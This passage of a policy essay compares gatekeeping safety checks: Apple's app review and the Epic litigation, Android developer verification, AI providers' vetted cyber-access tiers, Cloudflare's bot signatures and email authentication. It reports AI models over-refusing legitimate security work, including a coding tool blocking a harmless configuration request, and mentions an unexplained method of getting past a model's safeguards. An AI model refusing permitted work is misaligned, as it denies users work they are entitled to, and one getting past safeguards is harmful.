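| Closed a developer's account | 193,035 | 10,127 appeals, 499 accounts restored (4.9%) |

Apple says the success rate is low because most appeals concern apps and accounts it removed for fraud or illegality. That is plausible, since Apple cited fraud for 99.8% of the accounts it closed. But the numbers would look the same if Apple rarely admitted mistakes, and the report gives no figure for appeals against ordinary rejections. Few developers use the formal complaint route that EU law requires. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, which took Apple an average of four days each.

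Most rejections have little to do with danger. Apple cited its safety rules for 151,159 submissions and its performance rules, which cover things like crashes and unfinished features, for 1,354,418. But the safety count leaves out some protective work, because Apple rejected more than 443,000 submissions for privacy violations and files those under its legal rules.

Apple had about 500 human reviewers at the time of its 2021 trial against Epic Games. If it still had 500, each would now have to handle 350 submissions a week, or one every seven minutes. A former head of app review put the error rate at about 15% in 2015. At that rate Apple would make nearly 1.4 million wrong decisions a year, although its software has probably improved since then.

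### What the review prevents

Apple rejected 371,000 submissions as spam, copies or misleading apps, and 22,000 with hidden features, according to *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). These figures are better evidence about app review than the headline $2.2 billion. Much of that money concerns payments, including purchases with stolen cards, which Apple could block even if it approved every app.

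Apple also removed nearly 59,000 apps that changed after approval, such as a calculator that turned into a tool for fraud. These removals show that reviewers can be fooled and that Apple keeps checking apps after approving them. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) notes that fraudulent apps still sometimes get through.

None of these figures measures harm prevented. A scammer whom Apple rejects three times adds three to the count, and some rejected apps would have attracted no users anyway. Measuring the benefit would require comparing similar phones with and without review, but iPhones and Android phones differ in too many other ways for that.

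### Security in Epic v. Apple

Epic, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 after Apple removed the game for taking payments directly. Epic wanted to open its own store on the iPhone. The courts used a test called the rule of reason. Epic had to show that Apple's restrictions harmed competition, Apple had to show a legitimate benefit, and Epic then had to show a substantially less restrictive way of achieving it.

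Epic showed harm. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, found that Apple's control over game distribution had raised developers' costs. The appeals court's 2023 opinion in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* cites Steam, a computer game store that had long charged a 30% commission and lowered it to 20% when Epic opened a rival store. But Steam gave the lower rate only to its best-selling games, so most small developers gained nothing directly.

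The evidence that Apple used app review against competitors was weaker. The former head of app review testified that he believed it had, and Epic cited Apple's rejection of Google Voice, a calling app. The judge found little objective evidence beyond his testimony. Any gatekeeper with its own products has a conflict of interest, but this case is some reason for caution about assuming that the conflict affects decisions, since Epic couldn't show this even with access to Apple's internal emails.

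In Epic's case against Apple, the appeals court sided with Apple on security. It rejected the argument from Epic's allies that safety was a social goal competition law should ignore, reasoning that buyers want safety and that a company offering more of it is competing. In surveys from the trial, 50% to 62% of iPhone users said security and privacy were important in their decision to buy. People who preferred lower prices and more choice could buy an Android phone.

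The court then had to decide whether Apple could protect users without controlling every sale. Epic proposed notarisation, the system Apple already used on Mac computers. Mac developers can send an app to Apple for a malware scan and then distribute it anywhere, while unscanned apps carry a warning. The court held that a scan without human reviewers would not be "virtually as effective", because it couldn't catch an app that tricks people by posing as something else. Epic also never made clear whether its version would include human review or how Apple would charge for its technology.

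This conclusion seems fair on Epic's evidence but too generous to gatekeepers as a general rule. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, had confirmed at trial that Apple could review an app and then return it to the developer to distribute elsewhere. The American Antitrust Institute's *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* criticises the standard as demanding because the court rejected an alternative based on a system Apple already ran. The digital rights group EFF (2022) had argued in a brief that users have different security needs and that Apple applied its rules inconsistently and without transparency.

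### The fee on outside payments

Apple lost on a smaller but important point, and in 2021 Gonzalez Rogers ordered it to let developers link to other ways of paying. When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed the links but removed nearly every reason to use them by charging 27% on purchases made within seven days of a user tapping one. A developer who also paid a card company 3% would pay 30% in total, the same as before. Small developers were charged 12%, which with the card fee came to the 15% they already paid.

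The judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025 and banned any commission on linked purchases. In December 2025 the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but told her to decide what Apple could charge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025). The court said Apple was entitled to some payment for its technology. Apple has since proposed 15% for standard apps, 10% for subscription renewals and 5% for small developers, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). With a 3% card fee, a small developer would pay 8% instead of 15%. Apple currently charges nothing on linked purchases, and the judge has not set a rate.

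The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027. The only question it agreed to consider is when a judge may hold a company in contempt for conduct that the judge's order did not mention. The docket for *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) lists briefs from 32 states and from Spotify, Match Group and Microsoft. The case will not reopen the security argument, so the ruling that let Apple keep its control over US distribution stands.

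### Checks on apps sold outside the App Store

Epic failed to win the right to alternative iPhone app stores in court, but the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to let Europeans install apps from other stores since March 2024. Apple responded with a version of notarisation that does include human review. Apple checks every iPhone app for malware, fraud and misleading descriptions, and leaves matters such as taste and business model to the other store.

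Apple still inspects its competitors' products. In July 2024 Epic complained that Apple had twice refused to notarise its games store because the buttons looked too much like the App Store's. Apple approved the store soon afterwards and asked Epic to change the buttons later. The episode shows that a gatekeeper that writes the criteria for a safety check can extend it to details such as button design, though similar buttons could conceivably confuse people.

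Apple also restricted which developers could offer downloads from their own websites when it began allowing this in 2024. A developer needed two years in good standing and an app with over a million first-time installs in the EU in the previous year. A new developer could meet neither condition. Unlike exemptions for small firms, such a threshold reserves the freedom for developers that are already large.

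The safety results so far are encouraging but thin. MLex reports that in Epic's Australian case against Apple, Federighi conceded under cross-examination that the sky had not fallen after the EU opened up the App Store. He was speaking only months after the change, when other stores probably had few users. But Apple says it blocked 2.9 million attempts in one month to install or open apps distributed illicitly outside approved stores. That figure counts attempts rather than people and covers apps that had bypassed the European checks, so it doesn't show that approved rival stores are dangerous.

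### App Tracking Transparency

In April 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the app can't read the phone's advertising identifier, which advertisers use to match an ad to a later purchase. Apple enforces this rule, App Tracking Transparency, through app review.

France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over how it applied the rule between 2021 and 2023. The authority found Apple's method neither necessary nor proportionate, though it did not object to the aim of protecting privacy. Apple's prompt alone did not satisfy European privacy law, so apps had to show a second one. Users could refuse tracking once but had to consent twice, and Apple did not impose the same steps on itself. The authority thought small publishers suffered most, since large platforms have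 plenty of their own data. Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025 for similar reasons.

Small advertisers lost out too. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) compared ads on Meta's platforms that relied on data about what people bought elsewhere with ads that aimed only for clicks. After Apple's change, the click rate of the data-dependent ads fell by about 37% relative to the others. Online shops that had relied heavily on Meta lost revenue, and the losses were concentrated among smaller firms.

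Apple's privacy rule put small shops at a disadvantage without imposing a compliance cost. A shop with ten employees paid Apple nothing and filled in no forms, but it could no longer find customers cheaply, whereas a famous brand has customers who come looking for it. The study doesn't measure how much people valued the extra privacy, so it doesn't show whether the rule was worthwhile. The French and Italian decisions suggest that Apple could have kept most of the privacy benefit with a single, even-handed prompt.

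### Android developer verification

Android has always let people install apps from outside Google's store, though with more warnings. Google was more open than Apple but still lost its own case against Epic. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025), the appeals court upheld an injunction based on a jury's verdict. In August 2026, a judge ordered Google to simplify the steps for finding rival stores, which he said contained "anti-competitive friction", according to Law360's *'Anticompetitive Friction'*.

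Google meanwhile announced a new safeguard for the same route in August 2025. Phones with Google's certification, which most Android phones outside China have, would install apps from any source only if the developer had verified their identity. A developer has to give a legal name, an address and contact details, sometimes with an identity document, and pay a one-time fee of $25. Organisations also need a business identification number. Google does not review the app's content as part of this check. It justified the rule by reporting over 50 times more malware in apps from the internet than in its own store. An identity check should slow down scammers who can return under new names.

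The strongest objection came from F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of open-source Android apps. F-Droid takes published source code, builds the app itself and often signs it with its own key. It argued that it could not force volunteer developers to register with Google, and that registering their apps for them would amount to taking over the apps' identities. Some of these developers are anonymous, and some have stopped maintaining their apps. F-Droid warned that the rule would end the project in its present form. The $25 fee was a minor issue, since it would not stop many developers. F-Droid objected to needing Google's permission to distribute software unrelated to Google.

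Google created free accounts, with no identity document required, for students and hobbyists who share an app with up to 20 devices. It also promised a way for experienced users to install unverified apps. Under the design it published in March 2026, the user turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone and waits a day before continuing. After doing this once, they can install unverified apps on that phone indefinitely.

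The delay is a sensible defence against scams, because a caller pretending to be from the bank relies on hurrying the victim, but it also puts off honest newcomers. If F-Droid persuades 1,000 people to try an app and 600 do not return the next day, it has lost 600 users to a safeguard that does not apply to Google's store. F-Droid's volunteers cannot shorten the wait by behaving well, although a sender with a clean record can do so with an email filter.

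Google scheduled the rule to start on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and in other countries from 2027. This staggered start makes it an unusually good test of entrenchment, because F-Droid offers the same catalogue everywhere. If F-Droid installs fall in those four countries but hold steady in neighbouring ones, the rule is the likely cause. Two months is too short to show whether developers stop publishing. The most useful figure would be the share of people starting the one-day wait who finish it, but only Google can collect that.

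### How review helps unknown developers

Central review can also help small developers by giving them some of the trust that would otherwise take years to earn. People hesitate to install software from strangers. Suppose an app is worth $5 to a user, who thinks there is a 2% chance that an unknown developer's app will cause $500 of damage. The expected loss is $10, so the user declines. If review cuts the chance to 0.5%, the expected loss is $2.50 and the user installs the app. A famous company's app might carry a 0.1% risk without any review, so users would install it either way.

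The judge in Epic's case accepted this reasoning. She found that developers suffered delays and mistaken rejections, but that people downloaded apps freely because they trusted the store, which benefited small and new developers. Large developers could manage without that benefit. Match Group, which owns the dating app Tinder, found that only 6% of new users discovered its apps through Apple.

Apple's figures are consistent with the argument that app review helps unknown developers by giving people a reason to trust their apps. More than 306,000 new developers joined the store in 2025. That year, 1,365,649 apps appeared among the top ten results in at least 1,000 searches, equal to 63% of the number in the store. However, people who search for an app by name already know about it, and nobody has shown how many of these developers would have found customers through a more open system. The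 argument also supports review more strongly than it supports requiring apps to go through Apple's store, because an unknown developer would gain the same trust from a badge that Apple awarded to any app that passed, wherever people downloaded it.

### Lessons for model providers

The most useful lesson is that a safety check can be separate from control over sales. Europe's iPhone rules separate the two imperfectly, since Apple still performs the check. For AI, an independent body could verify a security researcher once, and every provider could accept the result. One provider's refusal would then matter less, and no provider would learn a competitor's plans from the competitor's application.

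Courts and regulators also examined Apple's restrictions one at a time. The American courts accepted human review as a security measure but did not accept that it justified a 30% commission. The French authority accepted the privacy goal but not the double prompt. The same approach suits the restrictions set by model companies that have cut off rivals. An identity check on a customer who wants help finding software flaws has a clear safety purpose, but a ban on building competing products needs a separate justification.

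Model providers have less power over their customers than Apple has over app developers. A developer Apple rejects loses access to nearly all iPhone users outside Europe. But a start-up that Anthropic refuses to serve can buy from OpenAI or run an open-weight model, unless it needs a capability that only one company offers.

The benefit to newcomers carries over even less well. An app that passes Apple's review becomes available to hundreds of millions of people, but a start-up gains no customers by passing a model provider's identity check. Its users will probably never know about the check. The exception is a directory of outside apps within a chatbot, such as ChatGPT's, where the provider's approval does bring an audience.

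Model providers also have a harder job than Apple's reviewers. Apple can compare a finished app with its description, but a model provider can rarely tell the purpose of a request for help with hacking from the request itself. A provider that reviewed customers as quickly as Apple reviews apps would therefore probably make more mistakes, and it would need a faster and more independent appeals process than Apple's.

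## Lists of approved users and senders

A provider that can't tell a defender's request from an attacker's can still find out who is asking. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both began doing this for cybersecurity. Their public models refuse or divert much security work, but vetted customers get fewer blocks. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, keeps a similar list of approved bots. Small firms have reason to worry about such lists, since the first organisations on Anthropic's list included some of the largest companies in the world.

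### What the public models block

OpenAI trains its models to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as those to steal passwords, and uses separate software, called classifiers, to look for suspicious activity. It acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that both can affect legitimate security work.

Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model, has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic, but has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, it passed some risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, Anthropic could give a customer the model without the extra safeguards at little cost beyond the vetting.

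Anthropic told Axios that the blocks were deliberately conservative and would divert some legitimate security work. Its earlier public models also obstructed legitimate work. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Anthropic's coding tool in April to find interesting patterns in some configuration options and getting an error message about violating the usage policy.

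The blocks alone probably don't entrench Anthropic or OpenAI. A tester whom Claude refuses can switch to an open-weight model, and AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best of these were only 4 to 7 months behind on cyber skills. The approved list lets the big providers win such customers back. People who need the strongest model and can't get on the list lose out.

### Who got in first

OpenAI started its Trusted Access programme in February with identity checks for security professionals and a separate, invitation-only route to more permissive models. It also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), the first organisations it named in April ranged from open-source security teams to large enterprises. OpenAI's help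 page now lists separate application routes for individuals, enterprises and governments.

Anthropic began with the biggest organisations. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: three cloud companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services); four makers of chips and devices (Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom); two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike); the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if divided evenly among 50 organisations.

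On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose the partners because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people.

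That is a sensible way to choose the first 200 organisations, since a flaw in Windows exposes far more people than one in a clinic's booking system. It also favours large companies almost by definition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest security companies, received the model in April, while a ten-person competitor could not have qualified just by being good at security. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have used the list against its rivals in general, since Google, which sells competing models, was among the first partners.

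Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools. By June it had admitted 200, at most 0.1% of them. To help volunteers who maintain open-source software, it gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and later added a $35 million fund of credits. In October it began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models (Anthropic, 2026).

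### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic opened the process to far more applicants when it combined Glasswing with an older scheme that had relaxed the blocks on less capable Claude models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Members now apply for one of three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The rules below come from Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company has revised since the launch.

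| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks |
| Who can apply | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Organisations only | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government |
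| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

The lowest tier is easy for a small firm to enter. An individual needs a government identity document and perhaps a live selfie. A company gives its registration number, describes its security work and attests to basic controls, such as two-step login and replacing access keys every seven days. From 15 December it must use phishing-resistant login and stop using long-lived keys. For a ten-person firm, this means some extra work but probably little expense.

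Red Team Access is harder to get, though Anthropic's rules make provision for small testing firms. A firm qualifies for consideration with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm with no such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and evidence of recent work for a client. All applicants must also attest that they have controls such as background checks and organisation-controlled devices.

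Two experienced testers who left a large company to start their own would have to wait a year to use the small-firm route, but credit for finding a single vulnerability could get them considered sooner. This is less strict than a fixed probation period because skill can shorten the wait.

A company with its own testing team has to show that it runs a security programme. It can do this with the cybersecurity section of its annual report, an outside security audit or certificate, or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least 12 months. A listed company already publishes an annual report, while a private firm with 50 employees may have to pay for an audit. The limits on users, however, affect only large organisations. A bank with 200 testers, for example, would have to choose 75 of them.

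Specialized Access gives the earliest members a clearer advantage. Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government and sets no deadline for a decision. Glasswing members moved into this tier without new approval for current models, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's help page. Operating critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify a newcomer. An organisation that Anthropic picked in April may therefore have access that it would not get if it applied today.

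Members must let Anthropic retain data to look for misuse, and by default people may review requests its software flags. Organisations already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos can keep the exemption for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Retention is a reasonable safeguard, since a vetted employee can still turn to crime. But a security start-up may dislike giving records of its research to a company that sells a competing scanner.

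Anthropic's listed reasons for refusing an organisation include doubts about its identity, a risk that another party could compel it to share access, and work done mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days but cannot appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants who request a higher tier but qualify for a lower one get the lower tier while they wait, which limits the harm from a slow review.

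### Selling a service built on a restricted model

Approval normally covers only a member's own systems. A security firm that wants to work for clients needs a second approval for each service or product, and Anthropic divides these into three kinds:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and give the client finished work, such as a report. Applications are open.
- In a constrained product, clients use a tool that runs Claude in the background but can't direct the model or see its raw answers. Applications are open for Defense Access only.
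- Any other product, such as an assistant that clients can question freely, is not yet possible.

The reason for the distinction is sound, though the timing of the distinction is harder to defend on safety grounds. A hospital that receives a list of suggested fixes can't use the tool to make the model write an attack, and Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs with direct access.

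On 21 August, Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its own scanner, Claude Security, for Enterprise customers, and said it was working with partners to build the model into their tools. A start-up outside that group could register its interest, but in early October Anthropic was still not accepting applications for products under the verification programme. Anthropic's scanner therefore had a head start of more than six weeks over any new competitor that wanted to build on the same model. The delay may only be due to a shortage of reviewers, but Anthropic has little commercial reason to shorten it.

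### The restrictions of June 2026

For a little over two weeks, the US government controlled who could use Anthropic's strongest models. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

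Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed the concern was a narrow method of getting past Fable's safeguards. It said the method exposed a few minor, already known flaws that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not include its evidence in the letter.

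Some organisations kept access to Mythos Preview, the version from Project Glasswing. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names the American companies Dragos and Cisco among them and reports that ENISA lost access. Constantin attributes the difference to the export rule rather than to merit. ENISA does much the same defensive work as an American agency would, so its exclusion had little to do with whether it could use the model safely.

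On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. Everyone else still needed a licence. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were to regain the model. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. GovCon Wire reported that the department didn't say how many organisations were approved or give its criteria for choosing them.

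OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Semafor described this as the start of a system in which Washington controls the release of frontier models. The White House now also has its voluntary review framework.

In a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls on both models and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide, while Mythos 5 was again limited to customers Anthropic had vetted.

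This episode did not entrench Anthropic, the leading API seller. It took the company's strongest models off the market for more than two weeks, while customers could still buy GPT-5.5 or run an open-weight model. The organisations in the annex regained Mythos 5 at most four days before the controls ended, too short a time to change anyone's market position.

The method is more worrying for small firms. A company with lawyers in Washington can find out who is drawing up an annex and ask to be included, but a twelve-person security firm may not learn that the annex exists until newspapers report it. Without published criteria, the small firm also can't know what it has to prove. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would help small customers too, whatever Anthropic's motive for proposing it.

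A nationality rule also burdens providers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Under a similar order, a provider that already checks passports could keep serving Americans, while one that has only email addresses would have to suspend access for everyone, as Anthropic did.

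### Is admission a competitive asset?

Axios argued in June that Anthropic and OpenAI had become kingmakers in cybersecurity. Security companies used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The providers benefit because they can sell a dangerous ability at a high price to customers they trust. Once their credits ran out, Glasswing members were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

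Security companies advertise their admission to verification programmes. IRONSCALES, which sells email protection, announced that it was the first company in its field to join Anthropic's programme. Mark Lambert, the chief product officer of ArmorCode, told customers that verified access would give them a more accurate picture of their risks, according to SecurityBrief US. This advertising shows that companies think admission helps them sell, but not that their products became better than those of excluded competitors, which is what Axios suggested watching for.

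Even if access makes products better, a head start matters only as long as its effects last. Suppose security contracts run for three years and expire evenly, so that a sixth of customers choose a supplier during a six-month head start. If early access wins a vendor an extra 10% of those choices, its market share rises by about 1.7 percentage points, and most of that gain disappears as the contracts come up for renewal. The effect would be larger if early members also collected data or expertise that latecomers couldn't obtain.

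Defenders of these lists reply that the lists widened quickly. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks, and within six months of the launch any individual on a paid plan could apply for Defense Access to a Mythos model. Anthropic also expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June, so its power to choose who gets access would shrink even if it kept the list short. This is a good answer to the charge of lasting harm for defensive work, but a weaker one for the top tier, where the original members kept their places.

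The other reply is that without a short list, Anthropic would not have released Mythos at all. In April it had no safeguards it trusted to stop a Mythos-class model from helping attackers, so the list gave at least some defenders access. A small security firm left off the list was at a disadvantage to rivals on it, but it was otherwise no worse off than if Anthropic had kept Mythos to itself, and its software became safer when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixed a flaw in code it depended on.

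Anthropic could also have reserved ten of the first 50 places in Glasswing for small security firms and drawn them by lot from qualified applicants. This would have taken some reviewers' time and reduced public safety very little, since a small firm with verified staff isn't obviously riskier than a multinational with thousands of employees. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run work like Glasswing, and such a body would have less reason to favour the largest customers.

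The lists could also strengthen the largest model providers against smaller ones. A firm approved by Anthropic has to qualify again with OpenAI, and again with a newer provider such as SpaceXAI if it sets up its own scheme. Many firms will probably stop after one or two. A smaller provider also has to hire reviewers and deal with officials before it can offer the same service, and the developer of an open-weight model can't offer it at all, because anyone can download the full model. These costs would be small compared with the cost of training, though, and a provider could avoid most of them by accepting another's approvals.

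### Approved bots and agents

Websites similarly struggle to tell good automated visitors from bad ones, because a search engine's crawler and a scraper stealing every page can send almost identical requests. Many sites rely on Cloudflare, which keeps a directory of verified bots whose operators have identified themselves. Its customers can let those bots through while blocking others or challenging them with a test.

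In August 2025 Cloudflare added a category called signed agents, for software that browses on behalf of individual users. The first group included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, an agent called Goose from the payments company Block, and two start-ups that host browsers for agents, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

Signed agents identify themselves through Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard:

1. The operator creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website.
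2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short text that includes the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time.
3. The site, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

An impostor can copy ChatGPT's name but can't produce its signature. The older way to identify a bot was to publish the internet addresses it uses, which suits a company with its own data centres. A small operator usually rents cloud servers, so its addresses change and may pass to strangers the next day. Signatures are therefore an improvement for small developers, who can prove who they are with free software.

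Proving its identity isn't enough to get an agent admitted, however. Critics complain that although the standard is open, Cloudflare decides which signatures count on a large part of the web, and that developers shouldn't have to apply to one company before their software can visit a public page. Cloudflare also rents out browsers for agents, so it judges some of its own competitors. Its defenders answer that site owners choose whom to block, that any site can check a signature without Cloudflare, and that the first group included start-ups. One of them, Browserbase, competes directly with Cloudflare's browser service.

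The reply about site owners is true but somewhat generous, because most owners of small sites will keep the default settings. Even modest blocking can badly hurt an agent. Suppose a shopping agent compares prices at five shops, and one site in ten blocks it because it isn't on the list. It will reach all five shops only 59% of the time, while a listed rival nearly always will. Its users would probably blame the agent for the missing prices.

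In October 2025, Cloudflare proposed a common format that would let anyone publish a list of bots and their keys. If several organisations kept credible lists and sites accepted an agent that appeared on any of them, Cloudflare's refusal to list an agent would matter much less. Google's crawler, the largest, would still keep its advantage, because site owners want to appear in Google's search results and would admit it without any list.

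## What email filtering shows

Anyone with a domain name can run a mail server and email Gmail users without a contract with Google. The basic protocol dates from 1982, and its specification is public. Until the late 1990s, many servers passed on mail from strangers by default, as Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues recount in *Not that Simple* (2022). Spammers exploited this, and the largest mail operators added defences on top of the open protocol. Two of them, Google and Microsoft, also sell mail hosting, so their filters determine whether messages from rivals' servers reach their users' inboxes.

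### What a new mail server faces

Suppose a twelve-person accountancy firm sets up its own email server. When the server connects to Outlook.com to deliver a message, Outlook.com first receives the server's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Under Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, Outlook.com may refuse connections from dynamic addresses, the changeable kind that internet companies usually give to homes. Microsoft also requires a reverse DNS record, an entry in the internet's public directory that links the address back to a named server, as do Google's *Email sender guidelines*. The firm can meet both conditions by renting a server with a fixed address.

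A business that runs its own mail server can still be blocked because of spam from neighbouring addresses. Many receivers consult blocklists, which are shared lists of addresses that have sent spam, and some blocklists cover whole ranges. A reader of *Email is getting harder to self-host. Or is it?* (2024), an article from APNIC, which allocates IP addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, described a case in New Zealand. The reader's own address was clean, but a blocklist included the surrounding range of 8,192 addresses, and the business lost money and reputation. If one address in a thousand sends spam, blocking a range that size stops about eight spammers and more than 8,000 other senders. Blocking ranges is partly justified, because a spammer can often move to a nearby address.

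Some receivers also greylist unfamiliar servers. They reject the first attempt with a temporary error and accept the message when the server tries again some minutes later. Proper mail software retries automatically, but many spammers' programs don't.

The firm then has to show that its messages really come from its domain, using three open standards:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) is a list, in the domain's DNS records, of the servers that may send its mail. The receiver checks whether the connecting address is on the list.
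- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a signature that the firm's server adds to each message. The receiver checks it against a public key in the DNS records.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) ties those checks to the From address that the reader sees. At least one check must pass for that same domain. The domain's owner also publishes what receivers should do with failures: nothing, treat them as suspicious, or reject them.

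Without DMARC, a scammer could pass SPF and DKIM with their own domain and still put a bank's address in the From line. But DMARC doesn't stop a scammer who registers a lookalike domain and authenticates it correctly. Passing all three checks identifies the sender but doesn't show that the sender is honest.

None of this costs much. APNIC notes that free software covers every step, and the firm doesn't need anyone's approval, whereas toolmakers need C2PA's. A good reputation is harder to get, because the firm can't publish one for itself. Google advises new senders to start with small volumes and increase them slowly, and warns that suddenly doubling them could lead to limits. A small firm sends little, so its reputation may take months to build. If it shares an IP address with other senders, their misbehaviour lowers its reputation too, and when the address reaches its quota, every domain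 on it must temporarily stop sending.

### The bulk-sender rules

In February 2024 Google turned much of its advice into requirements, and Yahoo introduced similar ones that year. Google requires every sender to have SPF or DKIM, reverse DNS, an encrypted connection and a spam rate (the share of messages that recipients report as spam) below 0.3%. A domain that sends more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts needs both SPF and DKIM, a DMARC record and, for marketing mail, a one-click unsubscribe link. Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025, requiring SPF, DKIM and DMARC above the same threshold.

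The threshold helps small senders less than it seems to. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a domain that comes close to 5,000 messages in one day is permanently classed as a bulk sender, so a charity that writes to 5,000 Gmail users every Christmas has to meet the full rules all year. The 0.3% limit on spam reports applies to senders of every size. A choir that emails 200 Gmail users reaches 0.5% with one complaint, while a shop that emails 50,000 stays under the limit with 149. Google also helps with delivery problems only for bulk senders that meet all its requirements, which excludes small senders however well they comply. Microsoft's support page sets no minimum volume for such help.

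Microsoft may also have begun to require DMARC from small senders. In early November 2026, people began to report that Outlook.com and Hotmail were intermittently rejecting their messages. A missing DMARC record may be a factor, according to Windows Forum's *Outlook.com and Hotmail Reject Emails With 550 Errors* (2026), but Microsoft had not confirmed a change of policy or a cause. Small senders have no way to know whether Microsoft has dropped their exemption without telling them or the rejections are a fault.

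### Who hosts the mail

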